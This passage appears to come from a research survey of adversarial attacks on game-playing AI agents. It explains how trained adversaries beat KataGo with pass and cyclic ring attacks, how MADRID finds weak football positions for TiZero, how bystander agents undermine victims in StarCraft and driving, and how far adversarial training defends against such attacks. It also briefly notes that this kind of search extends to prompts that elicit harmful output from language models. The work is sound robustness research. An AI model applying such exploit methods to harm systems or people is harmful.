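**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly an agent overcomes an attack as it gets more time to think. The researchers raise the victim's search visits and record how fast its win rate against the adversary improves. For comparison, the victim also plays a copy of itself held to a fixed number of visits. If the victim needs much more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, extra search is an inefficient defense.

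An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. Tseng and colleagues found attacks that took little compute to train and caused blunders an amateur would avoid, yet some defended Go engines could overcome them fairly efficiently by searching more.

### Attacks through a neutral agent

An attacker may not be able to play as the victim's opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls only bystanders, such as neutral units in the strategy game StarCraft II or other cars on a road. The bystanders have no part in the victim's task, but their actions can still affect it.

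The attacker can't train on the negative of the victim's reward because it doesn't know that reward and sees only part of the situation. But it does learn at the end of each episode whether the victim succeeded. Peng and colleagues train a network with memory to assign a reward to every step from what the bystanders observed. These rewards must add up to a large number if the victim failed and to zero if it succeeded. This gives the bystanders feedback throughout the episode about which of their actions tend to precede failure.

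| Victim's task | Success rate, no attack | Success rate, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one marine a side | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight marines a side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, ten mixed units a side | 96% | 0% |
| Highway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

We can't tell from the success rates whether the bystanders misled the victims or merely obstructed them. Both driving scenarios had three hostile cars, and even an excellent driver might fail to cross a junction that three others were trying to block. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games, partly because even the best possible policy can be exploitable in a task that depends on cooperation, such as driving. A blinding test like theirs could help to separate the two explanations.

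### Searching for bad positions without training an opponent

Training an adversary takes time and usually produces one way of winning. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, a method that searches directly for many different situations in which an agent plays badly. It needs no gradients and trains no new opponent. The paper applies MADRID to TiZero, a team of agents that had trained for 45 days and was the strongest learned player of simulated 11-a-side football.

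The search varies the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. For each starting position θ, it compares TiZero with a reference policy, which may be one of 48 earlier versions of TiZero or one of three simple built-in bots:

estimated regret(θ) = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is the average result of four runs, where a run counts as 1 if the first team scores next, −1 if the second does and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps. Suppose the reference team scores against TiZero in three runs and nobody scores in the fourth, so V is 0.75. If TiZero plays a copy of itself from the same position, concedes in one run and the other three are goalless, V is −0.25. The estimated regret is the difference, which is 1. The true regret compares TiZero with the best possible policy, so the estimate from any reference policy is a lower bound if the averages are accurate.

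MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and keeps the position with the highest regret for each cell and reference policy. At each step, it takes a stored position, moves the players and the ball by small random amounts, and re-estimates the regret. The new position replaces the one stored in its cell if it has higher regret. The grid makes the search cover the whole pitch instead of collecting variations on a single weakness.

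On random starting positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. On the positions that MADRID found, the reference teams scored about 70% of the time, in episodes less than a twentieth as long as a full match. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when a better position was available, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents without tackling them, so an attacker who dribbled slowly could walk past three of them and score. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) extended this kind of search to prompts that make language models produce harmful output.

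Some of the recorded regret is probably due to luck, because chance affects football simulations considerably, each estimate rests on only four runs, and the method keeps the highest estimates. Mistakes such as own goals are still easy to confirm by watching the recordings. But MADRID can place the players anywhere, just as Lan and colleagues added extra stones to Go positions, while a real opponent would have to bring about the same situation from the kick-off.

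## How were superhuman Go engines beaten?

Researchers beat KataGo by training a program to steer the engine into positions it misjudges. In the most effective attack, the program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This program wins almost every game against KataGo at settings far too strong for any human in ordinary play, but it loses to beginners. People have since learned to carry out the attack themselves.

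### The rules that matter here

In Go, black and white take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a grid cross. The grid is usually 19 by 19. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures a whole group, and removes it from the board, by filling its last liberty.

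A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can't fill either eye, because a stone played there would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye is open. A dead group can't escape capture if the opponent plays correctly, but human players often leave it on the board until the end of the game.

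A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, players get one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that only their stones surround. In these experiments, White gets a 6.5-point bonus for moving second. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp-Taylor rules, the usual choice for computer Go, skip that step, so all stones left on the board count for their owner. An empty area that touches both colours counts for nobody. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version, which removes enemy stones only from areas that a player would keep even if they passed on every remaining turn.

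### How the adversary trained

KataGo learns by playing itself. The adversary instead played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from positions where the adversary was to move, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. The rest of the training closely followed KataGo's own.

The search follows the normal rule on the adversary's turns, but it must be changed on the victim's turns to run the victim's network and sample a move from the policy head's probabilities, as in Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero. It then averages its evaluations over the positions where the adversary is to move and any finished games.

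A trap might win if KataGo ignores it but lose if KataGo responds correctly. An ordinary search would reject this trap because it models KataGo as responding correctly. But if KataGo's policy head gives the correct response a probability of only 5%, the trap succeeds in about 19 of 20 simulations in the adversary's search, which therefore rates it very highly.

These predictions are exact only if the victim chooses its moves directly from its policy head, without searching. The adversary can predict a victim that searches by running the victim's entire search every time its own search reaches one of the victim's turns. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, that could take about 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the policy-head predictions, even against victims that searched.

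The adversary's network started from random weights because an attacker with gray-box access can't copy the victim's. The researchers also thought a random start would steer training toward finding weaknesses instead of simply producing a stronger player. The network had six blocks of layers, compared with forty in the strongest KataGo network they attacked, and each evaluation took about a forty-eighth of the computation.

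KataGo's training method makes it easier to learn from a random start because the network also predicts details such as who will own each point at the end of the game. The adversary can learn from those predictions even when it loses.

The researchers also used a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early network and move to a later one once it won more than half its games. In the longer of two training runs, it played eleven victim networks in turn, all without search. The last of these victims was then given more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move. For most of these steps, the adversary had to win 75% of games before moving on.

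### Getting KataGo to pass too early

The first adversary trained only against victims that played without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, also playing without search. Without search, that network is roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. This was 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, which Wang and colleagues estimate at 15,881 V100 days or more.

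The adversary seals off one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. KataGo could capture nearly all of these stones, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game with the weak stones still on the board.

For example, suppose the adversary plays black and owns a corner of 100 points. On the other 261 points, the adversary has 40 scattered stones, KataGo has 70, and every empty area touches both colours. If the game ends now, the adversary wins by 140 points to 76.5, including white's bonus. If KataGo captured the 40 stones first, it would win by 267.5 points to 100.

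In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and it predicted a winning margin of 134.5 points on average. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's own network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, close to the actual 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to evaluate such positions.

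KataGo's network, playing without search, was weak even against some very crude play. A program that made random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as white, usually because of the bonus points white receives. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

### Is this only a scoring technicality?

Many Go players thought the result was unfair to KataGo because, under human rules, the players would remove the adversary's dead stones and KataGo would win easily. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion on the Online Go forum, one player recalled that this version of the researchers' work had been harshly criticized, "deservedly for the most part".

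Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was playing by. Its network receives the scoring rules as an input, and their version of Tromp-Taylor was at least as common in its training as any other ruleset. They had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass as a human would. So KataGo made a real mistake, but the objection limits what the attack shows. The pass attack doesn't capture anything, and a small amount of search nearly stops it. When the adversary used the low-compute search, its win rate fell from 100% against a victim without search to 15.3% against one using 8 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 visits.

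The researchers gave a stronger answer by patching KataGo to prevent early passing and attacking it again. The patched version could pass only when it had no legal move outside territory that was already completely safe. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. The patch hardly changed KataGo's ordinary strength, since the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each.

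The patch created one new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, where neither player should move because whoever plays first loses stones. An engine that isn't allowed to pass may have to play there. In one position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version played into the standoff and would lose by 25.5. Another adversary, which started from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up these positions repeatedly. This adversary lost to the original KataGo, so any new attack on the patched engine also had to be tried on the original.

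### The cyclic attack

The second training run, against the patched engine, produced the cyclic attack. The attack worked slightly better against the original engine at 4,096 visits, so it did not rely on the patch.

| Attack | Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Original KataGo | 1 (no search) | 99.9% |
| Pass | Original KataGo | 8 | 15.3% |
| Cyclic | Patched KataGo | 1 (no search) | 100% |
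| Cyclic | Original KataGo | 1 (no search) | 100% |
| Cyclic | Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Cyclic | Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% |

At 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues estimate that even at 512 visits it would be rated more than 600 points above the best human player, enough to win at least about 97% of their games. The estimate comes mostly from chains of games between engines, so the exact figure is uncertain. The adversary used only 600 visits a move and still won most of its games, even when KataGo used far more than 4,096.

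This attack took much more computation to train than the first, about 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, already won 94% of games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits. The adversary needed fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but each game took a lot of computation because the victim searched deeply.

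The adversary learned another attack before it found the ring strategy. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo's network without search by surrounding large groups of any shape that were nearly out of liberties. The network overlooked immediate captures, but with 4,096 visits of search KataGo almost always detected the threat. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly attacked rings. It started to win consistently against stronger search only towards 500 million steps, when it had learned to set traps that KataGo had to detect several moves before the capture.

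The attack also needs a large board. The adversary trained on boards of 7 by 7 and larger, but it built rings and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### One game, from opening to capture

Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, analysed a typical game in *Game analysis* on the project's website. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary played white, and the patched KataGo played black with 1,600 visits.

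White's opening was poor. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human would also have had a large advantage from there. At move 20, white began building a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, white stayed close to the edges, so KataGo came to dominate the centre. Pelrine suspects that this helped white later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it could seemingly ignore moves there safely.

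At move 74, white started to use the "dead" stones. KataGo, playing black, had to go around them, and over more than a hundred moves its group formed a closed ring around them. Meanwhile, white surrounded the ring from outside.

The ring was safe as long as black captured the stones inside it or connected it to another living group in time. As a simplified example, suppose that black needs five more moves to capture the inner stones, white needs six to capture the ring, and it is black's turn. Black wins if it starts now, and would still win after playing elsewhere once. If black plays elsewhere twice and white uses both turns to attack the ring, white needs only four more moves and captures the ring first.

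Until white's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move, but KataGo played elsewhere. The game lasted another 109 moves after move 189, and white won by 83.5 points.

KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In another game on the same page, KataGo's estimate with 4,096 visits changed like this:

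| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |
| 273 | the adversary captures the group |

KataGo lost this game by 140.5 points. The adversary's estimates over the same moves were less confident and changed much more slowly. KataGo's large errors come from how its network evaluates ring-shaped groups, which are rare in normal games.

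The adversary's defeats followed a similar course. In ten lost games that the team examined, it always got KataGo to build a ring or a near-ring. In four, it missed a chance to capture the ring, sometimes because its search assumed that KataGo would not look ahead and so would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. The moves that saved it were mostly ones a player would make anyway to finish off a won game, so they don't show that it had recognised the threat.

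### Beginners can beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server. It reached a rank of around 17 kyu, a novice level, over more than 2,300 games.

This completes the non-transitive loop described earlier, because KataGo easily beats amateurs. The comparison isn't quite even, however, since the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's moves even when its opponent was a person. Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling the person better would have helped much, because the adversary's attacks often work poorly even against other versions of KataGo.

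### Other engines and attacks by hand

The researchers also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other engines at settings they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted the moves KataGo would make, so it was often wrong about these opponents. In an online comment, Wang said these wins also came from the cyclic attack. Though few, the wins are remarkable for a novice-level player, since even the best humans almost never beat these engines.

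Pelrine's results suggest that the other engines are more vulnerable than the low win rates imply. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move without computer assistance. *Human games*, also on the project's website, lists nine further games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, of which Pelrine won six. The adversary therefore probably struggled against Leela Zero mainly because it had learned to predict a different engine.

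Pelrine follows the same plan as the program. The attacker places a group that the engine will surround, then encircles the engine's ring as loosely as possible without letting it escape. The attacker must make the capture certain before the engine reacts and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine tried this on JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot then available on KGS. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the one loss, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine then gave the bot handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play starts, and still won when the bot had three, five and nine. With a nine-stone handicap, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any human or computer.

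Other people have used cyclic attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. One member of the Online Go forum tried soon after the attack became public, and in the first attempt captured a large group but lost the game. In the same discussion, a player later posted a win against a KataGo bot that searched 50 positions a move. That is a weak setting, but the player had only the published games to learn from.

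An attacker who works by hand doesn't need to run the victim's network, so they could learn an attack on an open-source engine and use it on a closed one, as long as both have the same weakness.

### Ke Jie and Shin Jin-seo in 2026

In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese professional who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go engines by "pretending to be an idiot". According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post by the Chinese media account 三言财经, Ke described this as exploiting a bug, not winning through real strength. He said that researchers first used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and that people then found they could do the same with messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the engine nine handicap stones.

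This is almost certainly the cyclic attack, since the weak program and the nine stones both match. Playing nonsense doesn't work by itself. Wang and colleagues tried several simple programs, including one that played at random, and none did well once KataGo had at least four visits. Pelrine's moves follow a precise plan, though they may look foolish. KataGo has also trained on cyclic positions since December 2022, so wins against older versions don't show how easily a person can beat the current one.

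Ke also claimed that knowing about the bug would have been enough to beat AlphaGo in 2017. That is plausible because AlphaGo belonged to the same family of engines, but Pelrine and the others tested different programs.

A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo two games to one in Seoul, where he received a two-stone handicap in every game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had done so by 2023, though with the cyclic attack.

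The time limits also favoured Shin. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on the second game in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Nothing in the reports suggests that Shin used an exploit. After a heavy defeat in the first game, Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The two stones were worth a lead of about 17 or 18 points at the start, so KataGo narrowed that lead in both games. By contrast, when the cyclic attack succeeds, the engine loses a huge group at once and often finishes more than 80 points behind.

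Shin opened the second game with the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated sequence that Wang and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of Go engines. Some variations require unusual moves that engines tend to miss, and KataGo's developer had added many of them to its training. But according to the newspaper, Shin chose the opening because it settles a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo still fought back so well in the middle of the game that Shin thought the game might be lost.

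The third game was calmer. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin had planned to avoid fights and hold on to territory, and that the game went as planned. Shin attributed the wins to playing "my own Go" instead of imitating AI, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). The best human player needed a two-stone head start to win two games out of three by ordinary means, while Pelrine, an amateur, could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win with the cyclic attack.

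## Why do Go engines misjudge cyclic groups?

Go engines probably misjudge large rings because they are rare in training games. A network can learn a shortcut that works for almost every other group but fails on rings. Nobody has established exactly what the shortcut is. Neither convolutions nor self-play training, both of which researchers have blamed, seems to be necessary for the mistake. An engine without convolutions also makes it, and so does a small network that learned from human games.

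### Counting liberties around a ring

The best-known explanation comes from KataGo's developer, David Wu, in a 2023 online discussion of the attack. In each layer of a convolutional network, a point on the board receives information only from the points next to it, so information from farther away has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties in this way, adding each stone's liberties to the total from one side and passing the new total on to the other.

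Suppose twelve stones form a chain with three liberties, each next to a different stone. A stone in the middle receives one count of liberties from the stones on its left and another from those on its right. The two counts cover different stones, so adding them to the stone's own liberties gives three, however many more layers follow.

If the same twelve stones form a closed ring, the counts never reach an end and keep adding the same three liberties. For a stone with no liberties of its own, the clockwise and anticlockwise counts each go round once in twelve steps and reach three, for a total of six. After 24 steps, each has reached six, for a total of twelve. The opponent needs only three moves to capture the ring, but an engine that relied on this total would not prioritize defending it.

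Real engines handle a ring this small without trouble. A few layers are enough to recognise it, and small rings appear constantly in training because they surround eyes. To count correctly around a large ring, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu compares the network's failure to do so to a common programming error, in which a program explores linked points without recording which ones it has visited. The program works if the links only branch, but fails if they form a loop.

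Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. At that rate, fewer than 4,200 of the 4.2 million games in KataGo's 2019 run would have contained one. The faulty count therefore works almost as well as a correct one in ordinary play, and it is easier to learn.

The best evidence for this account comes from editing positions. Wu found that breaking the ring consistently removes KataGo's misjudgement, even if the group inside is still surrounded. It makes no difference whether the ring's liberties are mostly on the outside or shared with the inner group. Another participant objected that KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports the theory, because it leaves the ring as the cause. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero, all made the same large errors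 when Wu tried test positions on them.

These tests show that the ring matters, but they don't establish that the network miscounts liberties. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, which blames convolution combined with scarce data, but said the details might be wrong. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he said that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake and gave a different example of a shortcut that fails.

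That example is about false eyes. An eye is false if the stones around it are not all connected, so the opponent can attack some of them separately and force the player to fill the eye. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A shape called the two-headed dragon is an exception. Both of its eyes look false, but the group forms a loop through them, so the stones around each eye are connected through the rest of the loop and the group lives. As with the liberty count, checking only the nearby stones doesn't show how the group connects on the far side.

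However, KataGo can also gather information from the whole board within a single layer, which Wu told the interviewer was one of the first improvements to the AlphaZero design. This made the network much stronger, but a summary of the whole board doesn't by itself identify which stones belong to one group.

### A Go engine without convolutions

The engines known to be vulnerable to cyclic attacks all use convolutional networks, or probably do in the case of the closed-source ones. To test whether convolution was the cause, Tseng and colleagues built an engine around a vision transformer, which can combine information from the whole board within one layer. Wu had said beforehand that the result could go either way.

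A new engine was trained with a recipe similar to KataGo's, but with a 16-layer transformer in place of the convolutional part of the network. It learned only from games played by transformers, whereas earlier transformer networks for Go had learned from games by humans or convolutional engines and could have picked up the cyclic-group weakness from them. Training the new engine took 563 V100 GPU-days, about 3.5% of what KataGo had used.

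The engine was slower to train than a convolutional one and weaker for the same computation per move. But *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, estimates its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits, comparable to the strongest professionals. With 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals. It beat Yilun Yang by 12 points and lost to Ryan Li, who used the Flying Dagger opening. It then won a rematch by 4 points after Li agreed to avoid that opening.

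Tseng and colleagues then trained the original cyclic adversary further against the new engine. The retrained adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. It still captured rings, though it tended to build smaller groups inside them and leave little open space on the board. Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at the same number of visits.

The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. In four of its wins listed on the website, it won by 86.5 to 130.5 points. In four of its losses, it lost by 261.5 to 337.5 points. The adversary evidently did not win by playing well in general.

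Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness, but their experiment shows only that an engine can have the weakness without convolutions. Architecture could still make a difference, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. A transformer could also learn a faulty count of its own, because it can draw on every point but still has to learn which stones are connected.

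In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the experiment, Wu put more weight on scarce data. Another reader had suggested that the attack on the transformer looked different, so the original attack might have been partly due to convolution. Wu replied that cyclic fights come in a vast number of kinds, since the ring may be large or small, with or without an eye, and the group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. An adversary stops exploring once it finds one kind that works, so the style of its attack is weak evidence about the cause. Engines learn ordinary capturing races from self-play, but too little of that learning carries over to races that involve a ring.

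### Mixing convolution and attention

A network that combines convolutional and transformer blocks does better on cyclic groups than a purely convolutional one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues introduced ResTNet, which alternates the two kinds of block. On 19-by-19 boards, they compared a version with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks to a network with ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong players on Tygem, an online Go server.

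The researchers used 24 published games in which the cyclic adversary had built rings against KataGo. They first tested how well each network predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end, on a scale from 1 for black to −1 for white. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid, out of a possible 4. The hybrid's error was much lower, but still no better than the error of 1 that a network would get by always predicting 0, meaning "don't know".

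Each network then played the adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions with a ring already on the board. The table shows these results beside those for the transformer engine.

| Victim | Learned from | Adversary | Adversary's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 512 visits | Self-play | Original | 2.5% |
| Transformer, 65,536 visits | Self-play | Retrained | 78% |
| Convolutional, ten blocks | Human games | Original, ring already built | 70.4% |
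| Hybrid, ten blocks | Human games | Original, ring already built | 23.9% |

The hybrid cut the success rate by two-thirds, so architecture probably affects how easily a network learns to judge rings. But Ju and colleagues don't report testing the hybrid against an adversary retrained to beat it, and the transformer engine also looked fairly safe until Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary.

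KataGo's developers released the first official transformer networks on 29 July 2026 and described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August they announced that self-play would soon switch to the new networks. In September they said these networks were probably weaker than they should be because of problems in training. The announcements include no results on cyclic groups. Any improvement there might come from the training data rather than the architecture, because KataGo now also trains on cyclic positions.

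### Why self-play can miss a mistake

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. This seems odd at first, because an engine that plays itself always has an opponent that benefits from its errors. In some idealised forms of self-play, the players provably approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

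One such method is fictitious play. In every round, the player chooses the best response to the average of all the opponent's past choices. If two identical rock-paper-scissors players both start with rock and switch whenever two choices tie for best response, they play rock once, paper twice, and then scissors, rock and paper for three rounds each, repeatedly. The shares of the three choices approach one-third. After t rounds, an opponent playing the best response to the average strategy could gain only 1/t per round, or 0.01 after 100 rounds.

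Without the averaging, the method fails. If each new player learns only to beat the latest one, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors, and every player loses all its games to the next. Wang and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues, note that self-play may not converge in non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors.

Another difference between real self-play and the ideal probably matters more for rings. The proof assumes that each player finds a best response among all possible strategies, but KataGo only improves gradually, using positions from its own games. The same network also plays both sides. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe, it usually won't attack one when it plays the other colour. The ring then survives, and the game's result confirms the wrong evaluation, so training doesn't correct it. Search can break this pattern,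 but only if it happens to look far enough down the right line.

Tseng and colleagues give a similar explanation, that an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. They reached it by elimination and did not test it. A direct test would need a strong Go engine trained by a different method. They suggest a 2022 method that approximates an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, but leave its use in Go to future work.

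The results of Ju and colleagues suggest that self-play alone is not to blame. Their convolutional network never trained on its own games, yet the adversary beat it about 70% of the time from positions with rings. Human games don't supply the missing examples because people rarely build such rings either. According to Wu, a notable case occurs in top professional play only every few years and is usually news among Go commentators. Self-play may keep an engine from discovering the problem, but training on any collection of ordinary games seems unlikely to fix it.

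### Should stronger players be harder to exploit?

Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real-world games have the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents non-transitivity, which is greatest among middling players and shrinks towards the top. If so, self-play might cycle between strategies early in training, but an engine as strong as KataGo should have moved past such cycles. Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own result, an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to most amateurs.

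The two claims conflict less than they seem to. The loop shows that a very strong player can lose to a weak specialist. But the adversary and the amateurs who beat it are both weak by ordinary standards, so the loop isn't evidence that very strong players often form loops among themselves.

Before Wang and colleagues' adversary settled on rings, it was consistently beating two later KataGo networks that played without search, but its win rate against an early KataGo network had begun to fall. The early network probably did not judge the threatened groups any better. From the games, the team's Go expert concluded that it played more defensive moves when far ahead, many of them unnecessary, and that some of these saved the group by chance. A stronger player stops wasting moves on groups that look safe, which leaves it vulnerable when it misjudges their safety.

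### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo. They compared pairs of nearly identical boards, only one of which had a complete ring. In a position from a real game, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring. The change did not affect any group's liberties, the life or death of any group, or the best next moves, and it altered the score by at most one point. But it dramatically changed many KataGo versions' evaluations.

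Each layer of the network the researchers studied has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed clearly between the two boards. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out in a second pair of boards, which the researchers built by hand, and more faintly in a third pair, where the ring was alive and KataGo correctly rated it as safe.

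The researchers then used the same board to compare the version of KataGo they had attacked with four earlier versions and four later ones. The last two versions, which had trained on cyclic positions, differed from the attacked version much more than the others did. The difference was small in the early layers and became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, it was concentrated in the same few channels that had reacted to the broken ring.

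This is good evidence that the network treats rings differently from other groups, and that the error arises fairly late in its calculation. The late error fits Wu's account, since a count needs many layers to travel round a large ring. The channels at layer 26 may carry a conclusion drawn from the count, such as which player is ahead. They probably don't hold the count itself, because a count passed between stones should change mainly along the ring, and these channels changed across the whole board. Their sign also depended on whose turn it was. To show that the channels cause the misjudgement, someone would have to alter them directly and check whether the evaluation improves.

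### A comparison with fragile features in images

A one-stone change that overturns an evaluation resembles an adversarial example for an image classifier. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that such examples work because classifiers rely on predictive but fragile features. These features correlate with a label in ordinary photographs, but people don't notice them and a tiny perturbation can reverse them.

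Their main evidence was an experiment with mislabelled images. They perturbed each picture until a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog, and then stored it under that label. A new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The visible content contradicted the labels, so the network must have learned from patterns in the perturbations that are also useful on real photographs.

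A liberty count that fails on rings is also predictive but fragile. Wu estimates that it would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of games, so training reinforces it. Learning such patterns also helps explain why one attack works on several engines. If networks trained on similar data learn the same useful patterns, they will share weaknesses, and the cyclic adversary did win some games against engines it had not been trained against.

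Image classifiers and Go engines differ in what they have learned. Classifiers learn patterns in photographs that mean nothing to people, who can't see why an altered photo of a dog should be labelled a cat. The Go network seems to have learned a slightly wrong version of liberties, a concept that every Go player uses, so people can describe the error, recognise it on the board and exploit it without a computer.

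An attacker can start with almost any photograph and change it imperceptibly into one that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. KataGo's error, however, appears only once there is a large ring on the board, and its opponent may need more than a hundred moves to create one.

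## Does adversarial training protect a Go engine?

Adversarial training protects KataGo well against attacks it has trained on, but much less against new ones. Each time KataGo learned to withstand one cyclic attack, researchers trained another that beat it, usually with a small fraction of the computation used to train KataGo. The defence has still made KataGo harder to beat when it searches deeply, as the later attacks win less often in that setting than the first one did.

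### Starting games from rings

Since December 2022, KataGo's main training run has started some of its self-play games, initially about 0.08%, from positions that show a cyclic attack in progress. KataGo's developers wrote the first of these positions by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy. KataGo then plays both sides from there. Ordinary self-play rarely produces a large ring, but these games begin with one, so the network learns from their results whether such rings survive. Tseng and colleagues report that the developers added more positions as online players found other kinds of ring, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

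The training took several hundred million steps to have much effect, but the effect was large. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the network released in May 2023 beat the original cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without any search. The 2022 network had lost almost every game without search. Since the newer network played without search, it must have learned to judge these rings better itself.

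Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps against later KataGo networks. It still captured rings, but built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, so five months of training had roughly halved the success rate, at least for this attacker.

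### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next attacked the strongest KataGo network from December 2023, which had undergone a year of adversarial training. One of their adversaries won 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to needlessly give away two stones where a rule against repetition stopped KataGo from capturing one back.

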